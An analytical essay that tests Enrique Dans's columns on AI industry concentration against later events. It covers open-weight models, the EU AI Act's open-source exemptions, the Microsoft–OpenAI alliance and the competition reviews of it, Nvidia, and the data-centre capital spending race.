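# Enrique Dans on Big Tech concentration in AI and the Microsoft–OpenAI alliance

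## Who Enrique Dans is and what he asked about control of AI in 2023

Enrique Dans, born in A Coruña in 1965, is a professor of innovation at IE University in Madrid, where he has worked since 1990. He holds a doctorate in management from UCLA, has posted daily on his personal blog since February 2003, and writes a weekly opinion column for Invertia, the business section of the online newspaper El Español. His CV, *Enrique Dans*, also lists a seat on El Español's board from 2015 to 2020, a seat on the advisory board of BigML, which sells machine-learning tools to businesses, and a role as "key opinion leader" at the Chinese manufacturer Huawei. These ties don't make his arguments wrong, but they are relevant when he urges companies to build their own models or welcomes Chinese ones.

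Dans's columns are opinion pieces, typically about a thousand words or fewer, with few figures and no method. But they make claims about where the industry is heading, and enough has happened since 2023 to check several of them. The claim he repeats most often is about whether a handful of companies will control AI the way a handful came to control social media and search. The answer depends largely on which part of the industry one looks at.

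### The layers of the AI industry

Chips are the bottom layer. Nvidia designs most of the specialised processors used to train and run AI models, while Google and Amazon design some of their own. The processing power these chips supply is called compute. Few companies own enough of it, so most rent it over the internet from cloud providers, which form the next layer up. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the largest. Their spending on data centres and chips is capital expenditure, meaning money spent on long-lived assets.

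The next layer above the cloud is models. Google and Meta train leading models themselves, while Microsoft and Amazon have relied more on partners, chiefly OpenAI and Anthropic. A developer can keep a model on its own servers and sell access through an API, the interface through which one company's software uses another company's model, usually for a fee per use. It can also release an open-weight model, publishing the trained parameters ("weights") so that others can run and adapt it. Open source in the strict sense requires more, including a licence free of restrictions on use, but Dans uses the term loosely for both kinds of model. The top layer is distribution, or access to users. Google has its search engine and Android, Microsoft has Windows and Office, Meta has WhatsApp and Instagram, and Amazon has its shop and the Alexa assistant. Of the five companies, only Google is strong in all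 four layers, though Nvidia is overwhelmingly strong in one.

Entry barriers and lock-in can entrench such positions. An entry barrier is a cost or obstacle that keeps new competitors out of a market; in AI the obvious one is the price of compute. Lock-in is a customer's dependence on a supplier that would be difficult or expensive to leave. Either can help produce a winner-take-most market, in which the leading firm captures most of the profit. Competition authorities can respond with merger control, the review of deals in which one company gains control of, or sufficient influence over, another. They can also act against abuse of dominance, in which a company with market power unlawfully harms competition, whether or not there was a merger. Governments uneasy about foreign suppliers speak of technological sovereignty, the ability of a country or region to make its own decisions about the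 technology it depends on.

### The column of 17 May 2023

In *El futuro ecosistema de la IA* ("The future ecosystem of AI"), written less than six months after ChatGPT's release, Dans (2023) considered the prediction that large technology companies would control AI and everyone else would merely use their algorithms. He found the prospect appalling, because whoever controls a widely used algorithm can distort its users' picture of the world. But he doubted it would happen because, he wrote, machine learning was plainly moving towards lower entry barriers. Within months of ChatGPT's release, many companies were applying algorithms to almost anything, and OpenAI's image generator DALL·E soon had rivals such as Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. The ingredients of machine learning were data, which almost anyone can compile, and statistics, which he called an open instruction book.

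This was a respectable view that month. A memo leaked from Google had just made a similar case. According to The Economist's account of the memo, summarised in *A stochastic parrot in every pot* (Carmona, 2023), open-source developers were building their own language models from free resources, thanks to a technique called low-rank adaptation. The technique leaves a model's weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional numbers, which is far cheaper. But it needs an already trained model to start from, and the most popular choice was LLaMA, a Meta model whose weights had leaked.

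Dans's list of ingredients leaves out compute. He noted that OpenAI was heavily capitalised but drew no conclusion from this. Eighteen months later, in *De modelos a agentes*, Dans (2024) described the same period quite differently, as a game for large, well-funded companies that could pay for vast cloud processing capacity. He thought that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, were reopening the contest to whoever was cleverest or most agile. In November 2025, Dans (2025) warned that OpenAI might come to represent accumulated power that would be hard to counter.

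Both pictures are partly right. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates that GPT-4, the best model of spring 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, took roughly a quarter of that and scores 148 on Epoch AI's capability index, against GPT-4's 126. The computation needed to reach a given level of capability has therefore fallen sharply, much as Dans expected. But the computation needed to train the most capable models has risen. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, is about 24 times the figure for GPT-4. The column did not distinguish between the barrier to building good models and the barrier to building the best ones, though the first can fall while the second rises.

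Dans still worried because of Web 2.0, the generation of websites built on what their users post. It had promised to democratise participation, but taking part meant opening an account with one of a few companies and giving up personal data. That exchange made some of these companies the largest and most powerful in the world. Their recommendation algorithms chose what people saw, to keep them on the site and clicking on advertisements. A month later, in *Algoritmos propios o ajenos*, Dans (2023) wrote that businesses could either use Big Tech's algorithms and recreate the old ecosystem, or train their own on their own well-kept data.

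The comparison with Facebook is a fair warning but a weaker prediction about models, because much of the lock-in on social networks came from users staying where their friends were, and language models don't hold users that way. Dans made the point himself after DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released a cheap and capable open-weight model and technology shares fell. In *Inteligencia artificial*, Dans (2025) told his readers that companies could drop OpenAI, install DeepSeek and save some money, then switch again when something better appeared. Customers who can switch that easily are much less locked in than Facebook's users were. The parallel holds up better in distribution, where an assistant is built into software people already use and accumulates their history.

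### Open source and the European AI Act

The counterweight, in Dans's account, was open source, which had produced many of the most successful programs in history and which he considered one of the best guarantees against manipulation. Whether it could play that part in AI would depend on regulation, and he had little faith in regulators. In April Dans (2023), in *La compleja regulación de la tecnología*, had complained of politicians who "play by ear" and overlook what restriction costs in competitiveness, though he also called it absurd to let technology regulate itself. (By 2026 the emphasis had shifted: Dans (2026), in *Cae mal la inteligencia artificial*, wanted AI regulated, audited and bound to explicit social goals.)

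In May he criticized the draft AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. As he described it, the draft would require anyone who put an algorithm on the market to license it and certify it against every possible risk. He argued that this alone would nearly rule out generative models built by open communities and so leave the future to a few corporations.

The draft was narrower than Dans suggested. Two committees of the European Parliament had adopted their version six days earlier, and Open Future's *Undermining the foundation of open source AI?* (2023) analysed it the same day. The draft exempted components under free and open-source licences, but not high-risk systems, systems that deal directly with people, or foundation models, the broad models that developers can adapt to many tasks. Makers of foundation models, open or closed, faced a list of duties that only the largest companies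 could easily meet, and Open Future warned of "regulatory moats" around big technology companies. A recital added to the confusion by suggesting that posting a model on an open repository did not count as placing it on the market. Dans had therefore exaggerated the mechanism but was broadly right about the danger. Others went further, and the claim that the EU was banning open-source AI became popular on social media. Bjarnason's *The truth about the EU AI Act and foundation models* rebutted that claim and pointed out that the text was still under negotiation.

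Dans had hoped that someone in the EU would have the common sense to amend the draft. In July a coalition pressed for amendments. Creative Commons' *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* (2023) lists Hugging Face, Eleuther AI, LAION and GitHub, which Microsoft owns, among the coalition's members. The Act that entered into force in August 2024 is much more lenient toward open source. Article 2(12), as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, exempts openly licensed AI systems from the Act unless they are high-risk, fall under a prohibited practice or trigger transparency duties.

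A separate rule for models, set out on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, exempts developers of openly licensed general-purpose models from preparing technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10^25 FLOP of training compute. The Commission's *General FAQ* adds that the licence must allow access, use, modification and distribution without monetisation. It also says that a company adapting someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original training compute, which helps the businesses Dans had in mind in June 2023. For Kimi K2.5, that threshold would be nearly 2 × 10^24 FLOP, far more than any ordinary company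 would use for fine-tuning. This is the Commission's reading, which courts could overrule.

By Epoch AI's estimates, several of the strongest open-weight models of late 2025 and early 2026 fall below the 10^25 FLOP line: Kimi K2.5 at 5.8 × 10^24, GLM-4.7 at 4.4 × 10^24 and DeepSeek-V3.2 at 4.2 × 10^24. Larger successors may well have crossed it. Some models fail to qualify for other reasons. Epoch AI lists Google's Gemma 4, for example, as open only for restricted use. The exemptions survived the revision of July 2026, when the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended other parts of the Act. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* is right that they are "not blank cheques", but the law has not crushed open-source AI. An open project that wanted to reach the frontier would face the full set of duties at 10^25 FLOP, though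 the cost of compute would become an obstacle before then.

### Where open-weight models stand

Open-weight models are a strong counterweight. In Artificial Analysis' *开放权重模型比较*, a running comparison of these models, the leaders in late 2026 are two Chinese models, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, followed by GLM-5.3 from Z.ai, also Chinese, and Inkling 2 Small from the American company Thinking Machines.

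How far open models trail the best closed ones depends on how the lag is measured. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found in May 2026 that it had averaged four months since January; in October 2025 Epoch AI had put it at three. *How far behind are open models?*, a post that pooled 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten on tests with secret questions. The secret tests deserve more weight, because developers cannot tune a model to questions they haven't seen. The gap looked small in July 2026, when Moonshot's newly released Kimi K3 scored 57 on Artificial Analysis's index against 60 and 59 for the two leading closed models, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. In April, Artificial Analysis (2026) also found three open-weight models comparable to leading closed ones at between half and a sixth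 of the price.

In 2023, however, Dans pictured communities of creators. The leading open models come from companies that have decided, for now, to give their weights away, and they are a fragile counterweight because those companies could stop with the next release. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, observed that the open models under discussion used to be almost always Meta's and now all came from China. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay in July 2024 calling open-source AI the way forward, but the company has since moved towards closed releases, as Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) recounts; Alibaba has shown signs of doing the same.

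Published weights also do not settle the problem of manipulation. Outsiders can use them to test and retrain a model, but cannot learn from them what its developer left out of the training data. Dans recognized this by February 2025, when he still hoped that Chinese and French models would reduce Big Tech's control but worried that if a model contains nothing about the events in Tiananmen Square, those events may fade from collective memory.

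Training a new model also takes compute, which owning a copy of an existing model's weights does not provide. According to Epoch AI's essay, Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined, and most such spending goes on experiments, not final training runs. A poorer laboratory can try to invent better methods than its rivals, copy their methods, or train on their models' answers. Only the last clearly favours the poorer side, and the essay's guess is that it reduces a tenfold gap severalfold without closing it.

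Running a large model is also expensive. Open weights are available to anyone "with sufficient hardware", according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) gives Kimi K3's size as 2.8 trillion parameters. Compressed to half a byte each, they fill 1.4 terabytes, about the memory of eighteen Nvidia H100 chips, and the model needs more memory to process text. Smaller models need far less hardware and are good enough for many tasks. A company that wants to run the best open model has to buy a rack of these chips or rent one, and the largest providers are Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

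## The Microsoft–OpenAI alliance

OpenAI paid for compute by finding a cloud provider to invest in it. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, a few months after OpenAI, which was founded as a non-profit laboratory, set up a profit-making subsidiary. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority gives the fullest public record of what followed in *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025). Microsoft added an undisclosed sum in March 2021, $10 billion in January 2023 and another undisclosed sum in October 2024. The first three investments came to $13 billion, which implies about $2 billion in 2021. The US Federal Trade Commission put the total at $13.75 billion, according to Thurrott's *FTC Warns on Big Tech Partnerships with AI Startups*.

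In exchange, OpenAI had to run its research, products and API exclusively on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, and buy a series of supercomputers that Microsoft would build. Some of the investment therefore came back to Microsoft as sales. Microsoft also received an exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology, which it built into Bing, Windows and its office software under the name Copilot. OpenAI kept the same rights, so both companies could sell the same models, and each paid the other a share of the revenue. The licence excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.

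Microsoft had very little formal say in how OpenAI was run. The non-profit controlled the subsidiary, and investors could vote only on the usual protections for their money. The 2019 and 2021 agreements had let Microsoft appoint a director to the non-profit's board, but it never did, and the 2023 agreement removed that right.

### Altman's dismissal and Dans's reading of it

On 17 November 2023 the non-profit's board dismissed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Two days later Microsoft announced that it had hired him to lead a new laboratory. A large majority of OpenAI's staff threatened to follow him unless the board reinstated him and resigned, and Microsoft promised a job to anyone who came. Late on 21 November, California time, OpenAI announced that Altman was returning, with a largely new board.

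Dans (2023) had published *La IA, los accels y los decels* less than four hours earlier, so the column describes Altman as still on his way to Microsoft. The popular explanation was that a board of "decels", who want to slow AI down, had thrown out an "accel", who wants to speed it up. Dans doubted this because Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a board member, had spent half his life developing AI. He thought the real quarrel might be between laboratory scientists and newcomers from the start-up world who could raise lavish sums with a PowerPoint presentation. On that reading, Altman and his deputy, Greg Brockman, were at odds with the rest of the company, which wanted to do things better, though not necessarily more slowly. The column mentions Microsoft only as Altman's new employer.

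The staff petition, already public when the column appeared, makes this reading hard to sustain, since most of the rest of the company wanted Altman back. Dans had better grounds for leaving Microsoft out of the causes. The CMA, which examined both companies' internal documents, found that the dismissal had nothing to do with Microsoft, which learned of it less than an hour before the public did. But the CMA also concluded that the board might not have reinstated Altman without Microsoft's active support. It considered Microsoft an influential actor and not the driver of events, because OpenAI's own staff and executives had organised the petition. The four days before Altman's return reveal more about who controls AI than the dismissal does, because Microsoft, despite having no vote on the board, could offer jobs to the whole staff and already had the compute and a licence to the models.

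### How the exclusivity ended

Both companies then tried to depend less on each other. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had spoken of a "mutual dependence", but El Cronista reported that Microsoft was diversifying beyond OpenAI in the eight months after the crisis. It hired most of the employees of Inflection, a rival developer, and made a deal with the French company Mistral. In a December 2024 blog post about Copilot, Dans discussed Microsoft's efforts to rely less on OpenAI's models and the prospect of models becoming a commodity, a product that buyers choose on price because suppliers' versions are about equally good.

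OpenAI wanted compute from more than one supplier. In January 2025 Microsoft replaced its exclusivity over new capacity with a right of first refusal, which meant OpenAI had to offer it the business before going elsewhere. Microsoft also allowed OpenAI to build extra capacity with other companies, mainly for research and training, while the API stayed on Azure. These terms allowed OpenAI to pursue Stargate, a venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX that planned to spend an initial $100 billion on data centres.

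OpenAI made a larger change on 28 October 2025, when it turned its subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. OpenAI (2025) valued Microsoft's stake at about $135 billion, or roughly 27%, which implies a value of $500 billion for the whole company. Microsoft lost its right of first refusal, and OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft's exclusivity and the revenue share would both end once OpenAI reached AGI, so each company had a financial interest in how AGI was defined. They agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any announcement that OpenAI had reached it. Nolan (2025) judged in Fortune that Microsoft had kept most of what it valued in the partnership and gained a stake that could prove a windfall.

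The remaining exclusivity lasted six months. When OpenAI announced a partnership with Amazon in February 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said in a joint statement that "stateless" API calls, in which the service keeps no memory of earlier requests, would still run on Azure, even if they came through Amazon. On 27 April, Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI could sell all its products on any cloud.

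| | January 2023 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own compute | From Azure only | From any supplier | From any supplier; Azure is the "primary" partner |
| Sale of models through the API | On Azure only | On Azure only until AGI, with an exception for US national security customers | On any cloud; new products normally reach Azure first |
| Microsoft's licence | Exclusive; excludes AGI | Exclusive until AGI; runs to 2032 and covers later models | Non-exclusive; runs to 2032 |
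| Revenue share | Each pays the other | Continues until experts verify AGI | OpenAI pays until 2030, up to a cap; Microsoft pays nothing |

As of early December 2026, the terms do not appear to have changed again. The companies have not published the percentage that OpenAI pays or the size of the cap.

### Why merger control never reached the alliance

Regulators in Brussels, London and Washington examined the alliance while it was still largely exclusive, but none ruled on whether it harmed competition.

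In January 2024 the European Commission announced that it was checking whether EU merger rules applied to Microsoft's investment (*Commission launches calls for contributions on competition in virtual worlds*, 2024). The free-expression group ARTICLE 19 and other organisations urged a full investigation (ARTICLE 19, *Submission to European Commission on Microsoft-OpenAI 'partnership' merger inquiry*, 2024). But a Commission spokesperson told Fortune (2024) that the Commission must find a lasting change of control before it can assess a deal's effect on competition under these rules. In June Margrethe Vestager, then the commissioner for competition, announced that Microsoft had not gained such control, and the merger review ended. *Competition in Generative AI and Virtual Worlds*, a brief by three of the Commission's competition officials (Kowalski, Volpin and Zombori, 2024), adds that this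 preliminary conclusion took account of Altman's return and Microsoft's short-lived seat as a non-voting observer on OpenAI's board.

British law lets the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) review a deal even if it gives one company only "material influence" over another, according to the law firm Macfarlanes. Material influence is the lowest of three levels, below de facto control, which is the practical ability to decide the other company's policy, and full legal control. The CMA can review a deal only if the investor has moved up to a level it did not hold before. It normally has four months from the deal, or from learning the important facts about it, to refer the deal for an in-depth investigation.

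The CMA believed that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019, and Microsoft agreed. But in 2019 the CMA had seen no reason to investigate a laboratory that sold nothing in Britain. When Microsoft told it in February 2023 about the $10 billion investment, the largest in the alliance, the CMA let the deal pass because Microsoft had probably gained its influence years earlier, through a much smaller investment, and the new agreement did not change the level of that influence.

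Altman's return gave the CMA reason to ask whether Microsoft's influence over OpenAI had become control. It invited comments in December 2023, according to its *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023). In March 2025, it decided that Microsoft had "a high level of material influence" but could not determine OpenAI's commercial policy. OpenAI had found other investors, launched a business version of ChatGPT aimed at Microsoft's own customers, and agreed to put ChatGPT into Apple's devices. The CMA gave particular weight to changes that reduced OpenAI's reliance on Microsoft for compute, the latest of which were only weeks old. It also stressed that it had not found the alliance free of competition concerns. The campaign group Foxglove was among the decision's critics, according to National Technology News' *UK competition regulator drops probe into Microsoft-OpenAI partnership*.

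Some of the evidence of Microsoft's power came from OpenAI. In December 2023 and May 2024, OpenAI played down Microsoft's hold over it, at first denying even material influence. In September 2024 it changed its position and described Microsoft's hold over five "critical inputs", with examples of how Microsoft had used it. The CMA redacted most of the details, but disclosed that OpenAI accused Microsoft of having an incentive to use the planned restructuring to increase its influence, and that OpenAI's internal documents and submissions described compute as a means of exerting "significant pressure". OpenAI was renegotiating its contract at the time and stood to gain from a worried regulator, so its complaints should be treated with some caution, but the CMA found support for parts of them in Microsoft's own files. An undated article by Threevector, which is thin evidence, reports that OpenAI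 later considered legal action for unfair competition when talks with Microsoft stalled. The two companies settled their terms in October 2025.

The US Federal Trade Commission used its power to demand company documents for a study of three partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. Its January 2025 staff report identified three risks. Cloud companies might restrict other developers' access to compute and engineers, their partners might find it costly to switch clouds, and the cloud companies might use their partners' confidential information to build competing products. One cloud company described the information it received as a "multi-year crystal ball" into future demand for AI infrastructure. The staff drew no conclusion about whether any partnership broke the law.

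Ferguson voted to publish the facts, but in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) he advised readers to skip the section on risks, or to read it "with tremendous skepticism", because a quick study of three deals could not support predictions. His objection to the predictions is reasonable, though he also wanted the FTC to make sure that Big Tech did not control AI companies in order to blunt their competition. In September 2026, the FTC confirmed a separate investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and others, which concerns dangers to consumers, according to Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026).

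### What an abuse-of-dominance case would have to show

Instead of proving a change of control, an authority would have to define a market, show that Microsoft dominates it, and show that particular conduct harmed competition there. It would also have to consider Microsoft's justifications. Under European law, it could challenge an agreement for restricting competition without proving that Microsoft is dominant.

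Each step is difficult. Kowalski and colleagues suggest separating the markets for what developers buy, such as cloud capacity, from those for what they sell. They warn that revenue is a poor measure of market power when models do not yet earn much, and propose counting users, downloads or API calls. Outside AI models, Microsoft is strongest in cloud services, office software and desktop operating systems, so a case would probably start there and argue that Microsoft used its hold on OpenAI's models to weaken rivals, for instance by keeping the models off other clouds or by tying Copilot to Office.

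The evidence on harm is mixed. In early 2023 OpenAI asked Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with one of Microsoft's products. The collaboration never happened, but the company apparently built its product anyway, using OpenAI's API. In January 2025 the CMA provisionally found, in a separate investigation of cloud services, that access to AI models was not yet a strong reason for customers to choose one cloud over another. If that is right, keeping OpenAI off Amazon's cloud did Amazon limited damage. Microsoft could also argue that the partnership led to products that neither company would have made alone, one of the benefits the Commission's officials would take into account.

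Vestager opened this line of inquiry in the speech that closed the merger review (reposted by IEU Monitoring, 2024), where she announced new questions to the companies about whether "certain exclusivity clauses" hurt competitors. She did not specify the clauses, but the April 2026 amendment ended the most obvious candidates. An authority could still pursue past conduct, though there would be less to remedy.

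### Whether the looser alliance removes the concern

The amendment is a good answer to the CMA's main worry, that Microsoft would keep OpenAI's models from its competitors. Amazon and Google can now sell those models, other companies can license them, and OpenAI can buy compute where it likes. Since these changes came from negotiation, one could argue that the market corrected itself faster than any regulator would have.

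The financial ties, however, have grown. Prior (2026) reports in *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* that Microsoft's accounts show $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI for the year to June 2026, when OpenAI also owed Microsoft $6 billion. Bishop (2026) reports in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that this revenue was $10 billion in the following quarter, about 11% of Microsoft's total. That is two-thirds more than the previous year's quarterly average. In *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, Corden (2026) cites an analysis of Microsoft's filings for the 70% figure. Even at $10 billion a quarter, OpenAI would take more than six years to meet its $250 billion Azure commitment.

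Microsoft also remains a major shareholder, although new investors may have reduced its percentage. The revenue share has always covered OpenAI's sales through other clouds, according to the joint statement of February 2026, so Microsoft may profit when Amazon sells an OpenAI model. These ties give Microsoft less reason to compete hard against OpenAI. They don't let it shut rivals out, so the old concern about exclusion has largely gone, and dependence on this scale also gives OpenAI leverage over Microsoft. The remaining concern is that the fortunes of two of the most important companies in AI are now linked, which is closer to what Dans had come to worry about.

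### "Too big to fail"

Dans (2025) published *Con OpenAI repetimos la historia de las Big Tech* eight days after the restructuring but did not discuss its terms. He presented Microsoft as an early ally and OpenAI as the current danger. He argued that OpenAI was following the Big Tech script of standardised models, mass distribution, dependence on the cloud, and customers and developers who could not easily leave. He wrote that its spending on data centres, chips and talent was raising entry barriers "brutally". He also warned that it was becoming so entangled with its partners that it might end up too big to fail, a banking term for an institution whose collapse would do so much damage that governments feel obliged to rescue it.

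The argument about lock-in fits poorly with Dans's advice earlier that year that companies could drop OpenAI for DeepSeek. The argument about failure doesn't depend on lock-in, because a company whose product is easily replaced can still bring down others if it has promised them enough money.

If OpenAI failed, most of its customers could move to another model with some inconvenience, whereas depositors in a failed bank can lose access to their money overnight. Microsoft would lose about a tenth of its revenue, much of the value of its stake and possibly some of the money OpenAI owes it. That would hurt badly, but Microsoft has other large businesses, and it could keep Copilot running on OpenAI's existing models if its licence survived a bankruptcy. "Too big to fail" therefore overstates the danger to users and probably to Microsoft. The description is more plausible for companies that are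 building data centres in the expectation of OpenAI's future payments and have less to fall back on.

Dans wanted Europe and Spain to compete, innovate and diversify as well as regulate OpenAI, so that no single company sets the standards. Neither this column nor the one from November 2023 calls for a merger review or a break-up. ARTICLE 19 and its partners had asked for an investigation while the alliance was still exclusive, when one might have made more difference.

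## Nvidia and the data-centre spending race

Much of what Microsoft, OpenAI and their rivals spend on compute goes to Nvidia. In *Nvidia y el cambio de era* ("Nvidia and the change of era"), a column of 3 July 2024, Dans (2024) called the company the seller of shovels and sieves in AI's gold rush. Analysts were asking whether its market value could reach $4 trillion. Dans thought it was premature to talk of a ceiling on its share price, regardless of any antitrust suits, competitors or corrections.

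Dans was right about Nvidia's shares. Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* put the company's value at around $5 trillion in July 2026. Estrada (2026) reported in Fortune that Nvidia's revenue for the quarter ending that month was $96.2 billion, about double that of a year earlier, and that $89.0 billion of it came from data centres. The other $7.2 billion came from everything else, including chips for robots, so Dans' forecast that these chips would be especially important in Nvidia's next phase has yet to come true.

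Dans had reason to mention antitrust. The FTC had sued in December 2021 to stop Nvidia from buying the chip designer Arm, and Nvidia gave up the purchase two months later. Two days before the column appeared, Reuters reported that France's competition authority was preparing charges against Nvidia. In September 2025 China's market regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the country's anti-monopoly law in connection with its earlier acquisition of the network-equipment maker Mellanox. Nvidia also has rivals. According to DW's *AI ecosystem's 'circular' investment* (2026), Anthropic buys Google's chips as well as Nvidia's, and OpenAI has a deal with the chipmaker AMD. Nvidia's sales still doubled in the year to July 2026.

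### The race as Dans described it in 2026

Two years later, Dans (2026) wrote about the spending of Nvidia's customers in *La carrera hacia los números rojos* ("The race into the red"), a column published on 12 August 2026. He put the planned 2026 capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at about 2.1% of US GDP, and warned that this could push the cash flow of some of history's most profitable companies below zero. The column doesn't mention Nvidia, but it is relevant to the question of a ceiling because Nvidia's revenue is largely other companies' capital expenditure.

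Dans argues that nobody knows whether the profits will come from models, agents, cloud services, chips or applications, so the companies are buying enough capacity to enter whichever market proves valuable. If AI becomes a winner-take-most market, a company with too little capacity now may be shut out later. No company can safely slow down alone, although all would do better if they all spent less aggressively. Competition could therefore push investment more than 50% above the socially efficient level, which is roughly the point at which another dollar of spending brings society only a dollar of benefit.

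Data-centre buildings and power connections last for decades, but chips can lose much of their value within a few years, and their cost is charged against future profits as depreciation. Dans cited SpaceX, which builds computing capacity and rents it out immediately. It claims to recover its costs in under a year on some contracts, while its AI unit loses large sums. He asked whether such capacity would still be profitable once it stopped being scarce. He concluded that AI could transform the economy and still earn its financiers mediocre returns, as railways and fibre-optic cable had.

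### Where the 2.1% and the 50% come from

Dans gave no source for either figure. The first matches Wolf Street's *AMZN, GOOG, MSFT, META, ORCL Plan $700 Billion in Largely AI-Related Capex*, which put the same five companies' combined plans at 2.1% of GDP. In February, Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, estimated a slightly lower $646 billion, or roughly 2% of GDP, according to Silicon Canals.

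Planned spending had risen by the time Dans wrote. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, put the total for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $720–745 billion in July and $720–740 billion in October. Amazon's plan was the largest, at $220 billion. Adding Wolf Street's $42 billion for Oracle brings the October total to about 2.3% of GDP, so Dans's figure was a little low. The comparison with GDP indicates only scale, since these companies build data centres in many countries.

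The second figure probably comes from *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper by Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own. The paper appeared four weeks before the column and also describes a winner-take-most race. It puts over-investment at "around 50%" under a conservative baseline. Where demand is less elastic, meaning that customers buy little more when prices fall, investment reaches about three times the efficient level. Dans's "more than 50%" fits that range, but it is a model's output rather than a measurement. The model also assumes a winner-take-most contest, so its result can't be evidence that AI is one.

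### Why both companies invest

An example with invented numbers shows how the trap works and how much depends on that assumption. Two companies compete for future profits worth $300 billion before building costs. Each can build modestly for $80 billion or heavily for $120 billion. If both build the same amount, they split the profits equally. If only one builds heavily, it gets $240 billion and the other gets $60 billion.

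| Illustration: profit after building costs, $ billion | B builds with restraint | B builds heavily |
|---|---|---|
| A builds with restraint | A: 70, B: 70 | A: −20, B: 120 |
| A builds heavily | A: 120, B: −20 | A: 30, B: 30 |

If B holds back, A earns 120 by building heavily and 70 by holding back. If B builds heavily, A earns 30 by doing the same and loses 20 by holding back. Building heavily is better for A in both cases, and B faces the same choice, so both build heavily and earn 30 each when they could have earned 70. This is a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Investment Cycle* (Goswami, 2026) describes the AI race in the same terms, as one in which falling behind threatens a company's existence while overinvesting only costs it money. The companies could not easily agree to hold back, because jointly limiting capacity could break competition law.

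The dilemma disappears if the larger builder's advantage is small enough. If the larger builder takes $180 billion of the $300 billion instead of $240 billion, each company does better by holding back, whatever its rival does. It earns $70 billion rather than $60 billion against a restrained rival, and $40 billion rather than $30 billion against a heavy builder. With these numbers, the dilemma arises only if the larger builder takes more than about 63% of the profits. It also disappears if heavy building by both companies enlarges the market enough. At $400 billion in total profits, each would earn $80 billion, more than the $70 billion each would have earned if both had held back in the original market.

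The argument therefore depends on the claim that the winner takes most of the market. That looks doubtful for models, because customers can switch easily, and more plausible for cloud services, where lock-in is stronger. But heavy spending can still be the safer choice for a company that sees a fair chance that the market works this way and thinks being shut out would ruin it.

### Circular financing and the Ohio data centre

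Nvidia has helped fund some of the demand for its own chips through circular financing, in which a supplier invests in a customer, lends to it or guarantees its obligations, and the customer buys the supplier's products. In September 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI announced a simple version in which Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI would install Nvidia systems drawing at least 10 gigawatts of power. *Nvidia's $100 billion OpenAI investment raises eyebrows and a key question* (Kahn, 2025) cites an estimate by the research firm New Street that every $10 billion invested would bring Nvidia $35 billion in chip purchases or lease payments.

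That plan never became a binding deal. In December, Roytburg (2025) reported that it was still a letter of intent. Two months later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters that it "was never a commitment", according to Fortune (2026). Outlook Business reported in *Nvidia to Invest $30Bn in OpenAI, Previous $100Bn Partnership Plan Scrapped* that a $30 billion investment would replace it.

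Nvidia signed a deal on 17 August 2026 for a data-centre campus in Pike County, Ohio. SB Energy, a developer backed by the Japanese investment company SoftBank, will build and own the campus. Nvidia is investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy and guaranteeing part of the project's value, which should help the developer borrow on better terms. OpenAI, which also owns a stake in SB Energy, will rent the campus for 20 years. OpenAI (2026) says it will start paying as capacity opens, using revenue and investors' capital.

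In return, only Nvidia's computing systems may go into the campus. In *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*, Nvidia expects each generation of its systems there to bring in $150–200 billion, with several upgrades over the 20 years. This supports Dans's point about ageing chips, since each upgrade is another cost for OpenAI.

The guarantee covers the first 4.25 gigawatts, and Nvidia has an option to support the remaining 3.75. *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI* (Dina, 2026) explains the terms from Nvidia's regulatory filing. If OpenAI defaults or becomes insolvent, SB Energy must first try to rent the site to someone else at the same price and then try to sell it. Nvidia pays only the shortfall, up to $105 billion. OpenAI must then repay Nvidia, though it may not be able to repay much if it is insolvent. In its own post, Nvidia describes the support more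 broadly, as also covering some lease and power payments.

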